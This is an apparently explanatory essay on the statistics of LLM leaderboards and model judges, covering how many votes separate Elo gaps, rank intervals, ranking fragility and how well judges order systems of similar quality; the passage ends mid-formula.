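When a judge swaps two neighbors in the human ranking, the swap lowers the rank correlation even if the votes barely separate the two systems. An evaluator should therefore check how strongly the data behind each ranking support its order before comparing the rankings. Each ranking can be checked on its own, and the same check works for human votes and a judge's verdicts.

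### From Elo points to votes

The Elo formula turns a gap of d points into an expected win rate p. To find out whether the gap is real, an evaluator can compare the two systems directly and count the *decisive* votes, meaning those that pick a winner. The number needed is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

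| Gap in Elo points | Expected win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | about 950,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | about 38,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 100 |

For small gaps, n is close to 950,000/d², so halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed. Ties raise the total. About a fifth of the Arena votes that Ameli and colleagues analyzed were ties, and at that rate a 10-point gap needs about 12,000 votes.

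The same formula gives the smallest gap that a benchmark of fixed size can detect. With one decisive verdict on each of 500 prompts, a direct comparison reliably separates two systems only if they are at least about 44 points apart. With 80 prompts, the gap must be about 110 points. Asking the judge again about the same answers helps little, because repeated verdicts give no information about other prompts.

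A Bradley–Terry fit estimates the gap between A and B more precisely by also using indirect evidence, such as their results against C. In a full round-robin of eight equally strong systems, the estimate is as precise as one from four times as many direct votes alone, provided that a single strength score per system describes the results well. Choosing the pairs cleverly adds little to the precision of the scores. LMSYS tested a rule that favors the pairs where another vote would narrow the interval most, and random pairing needed 17,200 votes to match the precision that the rule reached with 16,400.

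### The middle of the 2023 table

In the 2023 table from Dettmers and colleagues, the human raters' second to sixth places span only 48 points, from Guanaco-65B at 1023 to Guanaco-13B at 975. Each pair of systems met on 80 prompts, so the win rate between them has a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percentage points. Two equally good systems could therefore finish as far apart as 61% to 39% by chance. That is a gap of roughly 78 Elo points, wider than the whole group.

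The real margin is somewhat smaller. Three workers judged each comparison, although their votes carry less information than three independent ones because they read the same two answers. The Elo scores also draw on each system's matches with the other six, which would halve the margin to about 38 points if all the comparisons were independent. But the comparisons overlap, because each system gave one answer per prompt and that answer appeared in all seven of its matches. Neighboring systems in this group are 13, 1, 25 and 9 points apart, so the votes don't establish their order. Only the widest gaps, such as the 48 points between the top and bottom of the group, might reflect real differences.

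Dettmers and colleagues report 95% intervals of ±1 point for the Elo scores based on GPT-4's verdicts. Intervals this narrow can only reflect the order of the matches, which the researchers shuffled 10,000 times. More shuffles would narrow them further without adding any prompts. The paper also scores each system as a percentage of ChatGPT's score on the same 80 prompts. The intervals for those scores are ±2.6 to ±5.4 percentage points, which the researchers call very wide, noting that many systems overlap.

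They also had GPT-4 judge the systems, except Bard, on 953 prompts from the Open Assistant collection. On the original 80 prompts, ChatGPT was 8 points behind Vicuna-13B. On the 953, it was 79 points ahead and rose from fifth place to second. Some of that change probably comes from a real difference between the two sets of prompts, with the larger set favoring ChatGPT. An interval of ±1 accounts for neither that difference nor chance in the choice of 80 prompts.

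### Overlapping intervals

Most leaderboards now print an interval beside each score. Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean that the systems are equally good. Suppose one system has a score of 1520 ± 10 and another 1505 ± 10, where both are 95% intervals. The intervals overlap, but if the two errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, so the gap of 15 is significant at the 5% level. The intervals would stop overlapping only at a gap of 20 points, where the p-value is about 0.006.

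The opposite shortcut, checking whether one system's score falls inside the other's interval, is too lenient. An 11-point gap would count as a difference, even though the margin is 14.

Margins of this size often put close systems in the wrong order. If two systems' true scores are 5 points apart and each estimate has a 95% margin of 10 points, the standard error is 5.1 points for each score (10/1.96) and 7.2 points for the difference. Chance then shifts the difference by more than 5 points in the weaker system's favor, putting it ahead, about 24% of the time.

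These examples assume independent errors, but scores from one Bradley–Terry fit share votes and opponents. The correct formula includes their covariance:

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The error from combining two scores' margins as if they were independent depends partly on how the leaderboard fixes its scale, since the votes determine only the gaps between scores. With eight equally strong systems and 80 independent comparisons per pair, the margin for the difference between any two systems is ±38 points. If the leaderboard holds the average score constant, each score has a margin of ±25, and combining two of these as if they were independent gives ±36, close to the correct ±38. If it instead holds one system's score constant, every other score has a margin of ±38, and the same calculation gives ±54. An evaluator with the votes can avoid the problem by bootstrapping the difference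 between the two scores directly.

The win rate that a gap implies also depends on covariance. In the model of Ameli and colleagues, each chatbot's performance varies between comparisons, and two chatbots' performances can vary together. The more closely they vary together, the more often the better chatbot wins for the same gap in average performance. The plain Elo conversion doesn't account for this, so a direct win rate is better evidence about two versions of the same model, which may vary together closely.

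Testing more pairs also produces more significant gaps by chance. Arena (2026) ranked 427 systems on its text leaderboard of November 22, 2026, which makes 90,951 pairs. Even if an evaluator tested only the 426 pairs of neighbors, and all neighbors were equally good, about 21 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. LMSYS corrected for this in its 2024 paper by constructing intervals that contain all the true scores at once with high probability, which makes each interval wider. Someone who looks down a leaderboard for interesting gaps needs this correction, but someone who picks one pair before seeing the scores doesn't.

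### The range of ranks a system could hold

A *rank interval* gives the range of ranks that a system could hold, given the uncertainty of the scores. An evaluator can build one from pairwise comparisons in three steps:

1. Compute an interval for the difference between the system and each of the others, corrected for the number of comparisons.
2. Count the systems that are significantly better. The best possible rank is one more than that count.
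3. Count the systems that are significantly worse. The worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus that count.

Arena publishes a simpler version, the *rank spread*, which uses only each score's interval. A system's best rank is one plus the number of systems whose whole intervals lie above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other systems whose upper limits are above its lower limit. The table shows seven entries from Arena's text leaderboard.

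| Rank | Company | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1550 ± 13 | 3,309 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1547 ± 7 | 15,792 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1533 ± 8 | 9,426 | 1–7 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1526 ± 8 | 11,852 | 3–11 |
| 8 | Anthropic | 1519 ± 5 | 49,021 | 4–13 |
| 23 | OpenAI | 1500 ± 5 | 33,159 | 12–31 |
| 24 | Moonshot | 1499 ± 13 | 2,974 | 9–48 |

The top two systems are 3 points apart, with a margin of about ±15 on the difference, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the second is actually better. The 23rd and 24th systems are one point apart, but the one from Moonshot has far fewer votes than the other and could rank anywhere from 9th to 48th. More votes would narrow that range, and combining the votes with a judge's verdicts might too.

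Arena gives Meta's third-place system a rank spread of 1 to 7. Its score interval has an upper limit of 1541, so it slightly overlaps the intervals of the two Google systems above it, whose lower limits are 1537 and 1540. Testing each pair gives a narrower range. Meta's system trails the first and second systems by 17 and 14 points, and if the errors are independent, the margins of error for those gaps are about 15 and 11. It is therefore significantly behind both and significantly ahead of every system from fifth place down, so its range would be 3 to 4. That range ignores the number of tests. With a Bonferroni correction for 426 comparisons, the margins almost double and the range becomes 1 to about 11, which is wider than Arena's spread.

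Rank spreads are therefore useful as a rough warning, but they are a poor test of whether two systems differ. Arena's announcement of the method calls two systems tied if their spreads overlap. By that rule the third and eighth systems in the table are tied, since 1–7 and 4–13 overlap. But their score intervals don't overlap, because the third system's starts at 1525 and the eighth's ends at 1524. Anyone choosing between two systems should test the difference between their scores.

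Rank spreads become very wide when there are few votes. In December 2025, the French-language ranking in *Text Arena* (2025), from LMArena (now Arena), had 52,096 votes for 178 systems. The system in first place had 179 votes, a score of 1503 ± 47 and a rank spread of 1 to 38. The rank spreads of 27 systems included first place. A judge that placed the twentieth-ranked system first would not clearly have been wrong.

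Evaluators can calculate scores and intervals for their own data with Arena-Rank, the open-source package LMArena released for its leaderboards. It computes the intervals with a formula instead of the bootstrap, which is one reason it runs more than 30 times as fast as the older code. It takes a list of system pairs and winners, so it works for a model judge's verdicts as well as human votes.

### Removing two votes

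Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

1. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Estimate, for each vote, how much its removal would change the gap between two chosen systems.
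3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a set limit.
4. Refit the scores without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

To check whether the top k changes, the method pairs each system in the top k with each system outside it, starting with the closest scores. A check on about 50,000 votes takes less than three minutes on a laptop. The refit in step 4 confirms every reported change. The estimates in step 2 can miss sets of votes that matter only in combination, so a smaller set than the one reported might be enough to change the top k.

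In one Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the first and second systems, both preview versions of GPT-4. Both votes were losses by the second-placed system to much weaker chatbots, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. When GPT-5.1 compared the answers, it preferred the GPT-4 version's answer both times. The voters may have made a mistake or had unusual preferences.

| Data | Who judged | Removed to change first place | Share |
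|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Tennis (ATP) | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
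| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Rankings based on a model's verdicts were no more robust than rankings based on human votes. On Chatbot Arena, changing the top system required removing a few more model verdicts than human votes, but on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, it required removing fewer. Lower places could be just as fragile. On Chatbot Arena, removing a single human vote or a single model verdict was enough to change which systems were in the top ten.

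Suppose the leader in a direct comparison between two systems wins a fraction p of the decisive votes. Its surplus of wins is then 2p − 1 of those votes, and removing that many of its wins erases the lead. This share is 2.9% for a 10-point lead and 0.3% for a 1-point lead, however many votes there are. A 10-point lead based on a million direct votes would be beyond statistical doubt, but removing 2.9% of the votes would still erase it. In a leaderboard with dozens of systems the share is smaller, because most votes don't involve either of the two, and an upset loss to a weak opponent moves a score more than a loss to a close rival.

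Removing two votes was enough to change the leader, so the order of the top two systems had almost no support, and calling one of them the best meant little. Huang and colleagues tested this by taking out the second system's matches, and then had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. When they took out the matches of the second to fifth systems, they had to remove 63, which is still only 0.1% of the votes.

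The result doesn't show that the whole ranking is arbitrary, because an evaluator has to search for the two votes, and ordinary chance doesn't remove votes that way. When the researchers removed 1% of the votes at random, the Chatbot Arena leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, and the leaders in the eight other datasets stayed first every time. The researchers didn't check whether anyone had manipulated the votes.

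Confidence intervals help, but they don't remove the problem. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with ranks that allow for the intervals, so that several systems can share first place. On Chatbot Arena, removing 29 votes, or 0.05% of the total, then changed which systems shared it. A system just outside a group of tied systems needs only a small change to join it.

The researchers suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because experts judged its carefully written questions. That is plausible, but MT-Bench may simply have fewer close rivals at the top, since it compares only six systems. The basketball data support this second explanation, because the top team's lead was about as fragile as the top chatbot's even though no voters decided the games.

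Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, said in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that if first place depends on two or three votes, users can't assume the top system will consistently do better than the others once they deploy it. They couldn't assume this even if the system's small lead were certain, because with a 10-point lead it would still lose about 49% of its decisive comparisons with the runner-up.

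### A real gap that nobody notices

Large leaderboards can detect gaps too small to matter to a user. Arena's ranking for software and IT services, also from November 2026, used more than 3 million votes to rank 427 systems. Gemini 4 Carbon led the second system by one point, 1,549 to 1,548. If that gap were exactly right, Gemini would win about 501 of every 1,000 decisive comparisons, an advantage nobody could notice in daily use.

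Price is often a better reason than a small score gap to choose one system over another. On Arena's main text leaderboard of the same date, whose scores differ somewhat from those in the table above, Gemini 4 Carbon has 1,527 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash has 1,498. The 29-point gap implies that people would prefer Carbon in about 54% of decisive comparisons, but its median cost per task is $0.05, against $0.01 for Flash. A company may reasonably choose Flash to answer millions of routine questions but Carbon to answer a few important ones.

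An average gap can also hide a large difference on a particular kind of task. LMSYS compared an early GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% on movie recommendations. An overall lead would understate its advantage on the first topic and overstate it on the second. With 30 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the movie result is compatible with no difference between the models, but the programming result is not.

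Evaluators should therefore decide how large a gap would change their choice before they look at the scores. Suppose they would ignore any gap under 20 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 52.9%. If the whole interval for the difference lies above 20, they can choose the leader. If it lies entirely between −20 and 20, they can treat the two systems as equivalent and choose on price or speed.

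If the confidence interval for the gap extends past either equivalence limit, the data don't settle whether the two systems are equivalent. A difference that fails a significance test is not evidence that they are equal. Showing that two equally good systems are within 20 points of each other takes about 2,600 decisive votes in a direct comparison, for a 5% error rate and 80% power, and showing that they are within 10 points takes more than 10,000. Few teams will collect that many votes on one pair, so the order of their closest systems will probably stay uncertain.

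## Judge agreement on chatbots of similar quality

A judge can reproduce a human ranking well and still misorder the pairs that people most need it to get right. Suppose a judge ranks 18 systems and swaps first and second place in the human ranking, third and fourth, and so on down the list. Only nine of the 153 pairs are discordant, so tau is 0.88, slightly above the best value that Gao and colleagues found for 18 real systems. With 63 systems and 31 such swaps, tau would be 0.97.

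### Easy pairs raise the average

Tau is an average over pairs, and in a long or varied list most pairs are easy to rank. We can group the 28 pairs of chatbots in the 2023 table by the gap between the two chatbots' human scores.

| Gap in human Elo score | Pairs | Same order under GPT-4 | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 points | 11 | 8 | 0.45 |
| 51 to 150 points | 10 | 7 | 0.40 |
| More than 150 points | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
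| All pairs | 28 | 22 | 0.57 |

The seven pairs with the widest quality gaps all include GPT-4, and without them tau would be 0.43. A tau from chatbots that vary widely in quality therefore can't be compared with one from chatbots of similar quality.

Agreement on single answers also rises with the gap in quality between two chatbots. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 agreed with people on each pair of systems, counting only votes that picked a winner. Agreement rose from about 70% for the most evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most uneven. Their systems ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained to chat. The 85% agreement they reported for MT-Bench is an average over that mix, so a different set of chatbots would have given a different figure.

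High agreement on uneven pairs is also weak evidence of skill. If people choose one system in 95% of the votes, a judge that always picked that system without reading the answers would agree with them 95% of the time. On an evenly matched pair, always picking the same system would give 50% agreement. GPT-4's 70% agreement on evenly matched pairs is therefore better evidence that it recognized good answers than its near-perfect agreement on uneven ones.

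Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries had the same problem. Deutsch and colleagues (2022) found that in recent research, new summarization systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, but studies of ROUGE's reliability included pairs of systems 5 or 10 points apart. When they kept only the pairs within 0.5 points, ROUGE's tau with human ratings fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on one dataset and from 0.73 to 0 on another. The tau for BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the closest fifth of pairs in the first dataset.

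Some of that drop may come from the human ratings. People rated only 100 summaries per system, which may be too few to rank similar systems correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that their estimates for close pairs are uncertain. Human raters also agree less with each other when systems are similar in quality, which lowers the ceiling for agreement between a judge and humans.

### Tau on close pairs only

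Gao and colleagues adapted this method to chatbots and added a safeguard against noisy votes. Their version of tau counts a pair of systems only if it meets two conditions:

- The two human ratings differ by no more than a threshold u.
- The 95% confidence intervals of the two ratings don't overlap.

The formula is tau-b, calculated on those pairs alone:

τ_u = (C_u − D_u) / √((C_u + D_u + T_h,u)(C_u + D_u + T_j,u))

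C_u and D_u are the concordant and discordant pairs that meet both conditions. T_h,u contains the pairs tied only in the human ranking, and T_j,u contains the pairs tied only in the judge's ranking. Lowering u makes the test harder. The interval condition excludes pairs whose order can't be determined from the votes.

Together, the two conditions can exclude every pair. If each rating has a margin of ±5 points, two systems must be more than 10 points apart to count, so a threshold of 10 would leave no pairs. The human scores in the 2023 table have margins of roughly ±25, so all 11 pairs in the first row of the table above would drop out. Testing a judge on gaps of 20 points requires human ratings with margins under ±10.

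Gao and colleagues applied the measure to their 18 systems, lowering u step by step until only 5% of the pairs remained. Tau fell sharply for almost every judge and set-up. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval prompts, it fell by 0.25 at gaps of about 40 Arena points, roughly the distance between an early GPT-4 and the open model Qwen1.5-72B. People would prefer the better of two such systems in about 56% of comparisons, excluding ties. GPT-4o's tau was 0.75 when it chose between two answers. If the fall began there, tau dropped to 0.5, and the share of pairs that GPT-4o ordered as people did dropped from seven in eight to three in four.

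Chance in the verdicts can't explain much of this disagreement. On 805 prompts, a judge with the same preferences as Arena's voters would order two systems correctly about 95% of the time if they were 20 Arena points apart, and more than 99% of the time if 40 points apart. The remaining explanations are that AlpacaEval's prompts differ from those of Arena's visitors, and that GPT-4o judges responses by different criteria than Arena's voters do.

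The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The strictest setting includes only 5% of the 153 pairs, or about eight, so reversing one pair changes tau by 0.25. The judges also all ranked the same systems and were compared with the same Arena ratings. If Arena's visitors happened to favor one system for reasons that the test prompts didn't capture, every judge would seem to make the same mistake.

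Deutsch and colleagues chose pairs with close automatic scores, whereas Gao and colleagues chose pairs with close human ratings. Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-33B, for example, are close in human ratings but not in GPT-4's. Choosing by human rating tests whether a judge can detect a small real difference. A team without human votes needs to know how far to trust a small lead in the judge's scores, which is tested by choosing pairs on those scores.

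Stronger judges also have difficulty ranking systems of similar quality. *GAUGE* (2026) had four judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, rank 25 AI agents on retail and airline tasks, and compared their rankings with a verifiable score for task success instead of human votes. Spearman's rho was between 0.84 and 0.94 over all 25 agents, but between 0.25 and 0.51 among the top 11, which were nearly equal. None of the four values for the top 11 was significant, and the two strongest judges did no better there than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, with 11 systems, rho has to reach about 0.62 to be significant, so the judges may have recovered part of the order.

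### The case for worrying less about close pairs

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that errors on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. They start from the Bradley–Terry model. If systems A and B have strengths a and b, the two possible outcomes of a comparison have log-probabilities that differ by exactly the gap:

log P(A wins) − log P(B wins) = a − b

Changing a verdict from the stronger system to the weaker one therefore lowers the log-likelihood of the data, a measure of how well the model explains it, by the size of the gap. On the Elo scale, a gap of d points lowers it by d/174. By the human scores in the 2023 table, a verdict for Guanaco-33B over Guanaco-7B lowers it by 0.006, and a verdict for Bard over Guanaco-7B lowers it by 0.58, about a hundred times as much. Under the model, a judge could go either way on a close pair, so a reversal there is ordinary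 noise, while a reversal on a pair with a large gap is much stronger evidence that the judge is wrong.

The log-likelihood measures how surprising an error is, which isn't quite the same as the damage it does. Any reversed verdict takes one win from one system and gives it to the other, whatever the gap. The damage depends on how the errors add up. Suppose people prefer A with probability p, and the judge reverses their choice at random on a share f of the questions. The judge then prefers A with probability

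p′ = ½ + (1 − 2f)(p − ½)

When f is 30%, every lead over 50% shrinks to 40% of its size. A system that people prefer 64% of the time loses more than eight percentage points, and one that they prefer 51.4% of the time loses less than one. Errors therefore reduce the measured gap between strong and weak systems by many more points than the gap between systems of similar quality.

Swapping two neighbors in a ranking creates one discordant pair. Reversing two systems with k others between them creates at least k + 1, because each system in between also changes order with at least one of the two. This is how Guanaco-7B accounts for five of the six discordant pairs in the 2023 table.

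Brocai and Becker tested the argument in a simulation. They gave the items normally distributed strengths and used Bradley–Terry probabilities to draw a human winner for each comparison. They then created judges that picked the human's winner in exactly 60% of comparisons. The judges differed only in how their errors were distributed, from evenly across all pairs to concentrated on far pairs. The correlation between the judges' rankings and the true ranking fell sharply as the errors moved to far pairs, even though agreement with people stayed the same.

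An agreement rate of 60% is realistic for single votes by anonymous visitors. Han and Kim cite an Arena analysis in which the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time when all twelve judges chose the same answer. In the simulation, the effect shrinks when agreement is higher, because all the judges then recover the ranking almost perfectly. It also shrinks when judges choose at random on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing with people.

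### What predicted a good ranking

Brocai and Becker then tested real judges, six small models from OpenAI, Mistral and Google. The judges ranked 200 school texts by how easy they are for students to understand, and 200 student essays by quality. Teachers had compared the school texts in pairs, and human raters had scored the essays from 1 to 6. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers measured its *consistency*, the share of pairs on which it chose the same text both times. The results for the school texts follow, with the closest and farthest quarters of pairs defined by the teachers' ratings.

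| Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Closest quarter | Farthest quarter | Spearman's rho with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

The two GPT models, mini and nano, had almost the same overall consistency, but mini ranked the texts much better. It was less consistent than nano on close pairs and more consistent on far ones. An evaluator would probably have rejected Gemma 3 4B because it gave contradictory judgments on 78% of the pairs, but its ranking was nearly as good as nano's.

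The study tested six judges on two sets of texts, giving 12 results. Across these, ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with consistency on far pairs, 0.56 with consistency on all pairs, and 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. Only the first correlation remained significant after a correction for testing several measures. With so few results, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, so it doesn't show that overall consistency is useless. The results also aren't independent, since each judge appears twice.

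Brocai and Becker ranked single texts, and they warn that their finding may not carry over to chatbot leaderboards. Two texts of similar quality are hard to tell apart, but two chatbots of similar average quality may give very different answers to the same question. One may solve a problem that the other gets wrong, then fail on the next prompt where the other succeeds. A judge could find each choice easy, yet the ranking would still depend on a tiny difference between the chatbots' total scores.

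Some evidence from chatbots supports the claim about clear differences. In Han and Kim's study, human votes significantly favored one system in 23 of 33 pairs. The two judges with the best rankings, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each reached the same conclusion as the voters on 22 of the 23. GPT-6 Luna, with a tau of only 0.17, reached a significant conclusion on 14 of them and was wrong on seven. An evaluator with a few hundred human votes could detect a judge that bad from the clear pairs alone.

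The formula for p′ assumes that the judge's errors affect both systems equally, so they can shrink a lead but not reverse it. This assumption fails if a judge consistently favors the weaker system's style. Such a judge reverses a 40-point lead by switching seven choices in 100, and a 100-point lead by switching about 15. Collecting more verdicts on these pairs doesn't help, because the new verdicts have the same bias.

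### When both answers score nearly the same

Individual answers of similar quality are also hard to compare. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used 29 tasks, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-4o mini, deliberately chosen to be similar in quality. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared each pair 50 times, with the order of the answers randomized. They also scored each answer separately 50 times, from 1 to 10.

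The judges gave the two answers almost the same scores. On average, a judge's mean scores for them differed by 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times larger. In direct comparisons, however, the judges usually named a winner, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own most common verdict. On one reasoning task, 56% did, which is possible because a judge could also declare a tie.

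The instability was concentrated in 15 of the 29 tasks, where 23.6% of verdicts went against the majority, compared with 2.9% in the other 14. Across all tasks, 11 verdicts were enough for their majority to match the 50-verdict majority 95% of the time, but for the 15 unstable tasks even 50 were too few. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in a model's output, reduced reversals to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

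Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate a very small difference. This is a reasonable explanation for the unstable tasks, but on the stable ones it is as likely that direct comparison picked up differences that the scores didn't show. The average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left the judges little room to rate one good answer above another.

The study had no human raters, so it can't show whether the majority verdict was right. Repeating a question 50 times shows which answer the judge usually picks, but people might prefer the other one. The study also covers only two older judges from one company. Still, its results show why one verdict on two similar answers is weak evidence, even when the judge expresses no doubt.

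### Ranking a field or choosing between neighbors

The two lines of research study mostly different tasks. Brocai and Becker asked whether a judge can correctly rank a whole field of chatbots, which depends most on how it handles clear differences in quality. Gao and colleagues asked whether it can rank chatbots that are already close, so clear differences are irrelevant to their question. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and leaderboards fill with chatbots of nearly equal strength.

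Tau over all pairs is a suitable measure for ranking chatbots that vary widely in quality, provided the evaluator also reports how widely they vary. Breaking the results down by gap, as in the first table in this section, takes one extra step and lets readers compare the judge with others tested on different systems. Errors on pairs that are far apart are worth listing separately, since they suggest that the judge and the voters value different things. In the 2023 table, three of the six discordant pairs are 59 to 101 points apart by the human scores, and two of those three involve Guanaco-7B.

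Developers usually compare a new version of a chatbot with the last one, and the two are nearly always close in quality. Suppose a developer tries 20 changes, each equally likely to make the chatbot 10 points better or 10 points worse, and keeps those that the judge prefers. If the judge is right with probability q, the expected gain per change is 5 × (2q − 1) points. Over 20 changes, the expected gain is 100 points with a perfect judge, 50 with a judge that is right three times in four, and zero with a judge that guesses at random. The factor 2q − 1 is the expected tau on pairs that close, so a tau of 0.5 on close pairs means the developer can expect half of the possible gain. A tau measured over chatbots of widely varying quality doesn't provide this estimate, even if it is as high as 0.9.

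The same gap appears when a judge picks the best of several answers to one prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all prompts, but choosing answers with it captured only 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have achieved over random ones. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, such as some being easier to answer well, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

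An evaluator who wants to choose between close systems should therefore report τ_u together with u and the number of pairs behind it. The evaluator should choose the threshold u to suit the decision, for example the largest gap that normally separates two versions, and fix it before seeing the results. If fewer than about 20 pairs qualify, a single reversal changes τ_u by more than 0.1, and listing the pairs with both sets of scores is clearer. In that situation, Deutsch and colleagues suggest collecting new human votes on the close pairs instead of spreading them over systems whose order is already clear.

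## Telling random error from a judge's systematic preferences

Collecting more verdicts averages out a judge's random errors but makes errors that consistently favor one system look more certain. An agreement rate doesn't show which kind a judge makes, because it counts every error the same way regardless of which system benefits.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose people prefer system A to system B on a share p of the questions. On a share u of all the questions the judge switches the choice from A to B, and on a share v it switches from B to A. The judge then prefers A on a share

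p′ = p − u + v

of the questions, and it disagrees with people on u + v of them. Item-level agreement depends on the sum of the two errors, and the ranking depends on the difference between them. That is why a judge can do well at one level and badly at the other.

If the errors have nothing to do with which system wrote the answer, the judge reverses the same share f of the choices for A and the choices for B. Then u = fp and v = f(1 − p), which gives the formula from the previous section:

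p′ = ½ + (1 − 2f)(p − ½)

As long as f is below one half, the order survives and the lead shrinks by the factor 1 − 2f. The number of verdicts needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so the evaluator needs about

1 / (1 − 2f)²

times as many as with an error-free judge. The factor is 1.6 when f is 10%, 6 when it is 30%, and 25 when it is 40%. A 50-point Elo lead, for example, takes about 380 decisive votes to detect. To a judge that reverses 30% of the choices it looks like a 20-point lead, and detecting it takes about 2,400 verdicts.

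A judge with a fixed preference for one system can agree with people more often than a noisy judge does and still reverse the ranking. Suppose people prefer A on 55% of the questions. The noisy judge reverses 30% of the choices at random, so it agrees with people 70% of the time and picks A on 52% of the questions. The biased judge picks B where people prefer A on 8% of all questions, and picks A where people prefer B on 1%. It agrees with people 91% of the time but picks A on only 48% of the questions. The table gives the chance that each judge ranks A first.

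| Decisive verdicts | Noisy judge (70% agreement) | Biased judge (91% agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

On the Elo scale, the biased judge turns A's 35-point lead into a 14-point deficit, a shift of 49 points. It would still rank A correctly against any system that people rate more than about 50 points below A. Real judges usually have both random error and bias, so the gap they measure is the true gap, shrunk by some factor, plus a shift.

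A judge's errors count as random here only to the extent that they don't favor particular systems. The judge may still give the same verdict every time. Han and Kim repeated 500 of their comparisons twice more, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's results never changed, although it often disagreed with the voters.

### Decisive judges and biased ones

JuStRank, a benchmark by Gera and colleagues, measures both faults in 48 judges. Forty of the judges each combine one of ten language models with one of four prompt formats. The other eight are *reward models*, which are trained to give any answer a numerical score. The judges rated the answers of 63 systems to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, producing about 1.5 million scores. The human reference ranking came from roughly 300,000 Arena votes on hard English prompts.

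The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a tau of 0.83. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4o at 0.82, so a large general-purpose model isn't essential to rank systems.

| Prompt format | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 100 | 0.75 |
| Label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good" | 0.74 |
| Comparison with an anchor, an early GPT-4 | 0.71 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is good | 0.68 |

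The choice of format mattered nearly as much as the choice of model, and the best format depended on the model. GPT-4o, for instance, did best with the anchor. The method of aggregation made no significant difference. Single scores did better on average than comparisons, contrary to what many researchers recommend, but these averages come from one anchor and one wording of each prompt. Gao and colleagues found that averaged single scores worked well with strong judges and failed with a weaker one. An evaluator would do better to test two or three formats on a small set of human votes than to trust either study's average.

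JuStRank also compared how well its judges ranked systems with how well they did on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two individual answers. The judges that did better on RewardBench weren't always better at ranking. Part of the mismatch may have arisen because the prompts differed slightly and developers often tune reward models for RewardBench.

The more useful results concern *decisiveness*. For 968 pairs of systems, Gera and colleagues plotted the win rate from a judge's scores against the win rate from human votes. Some judges pushed the win rates towards 0 or 100%. Where people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. The researchers summarized each judge's plot by fitting a curve with one parameter, α. At α = 1 the judge's win rates match the human ones. At α = 2 the curve is

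judge's win rate = 3w² − 2w³

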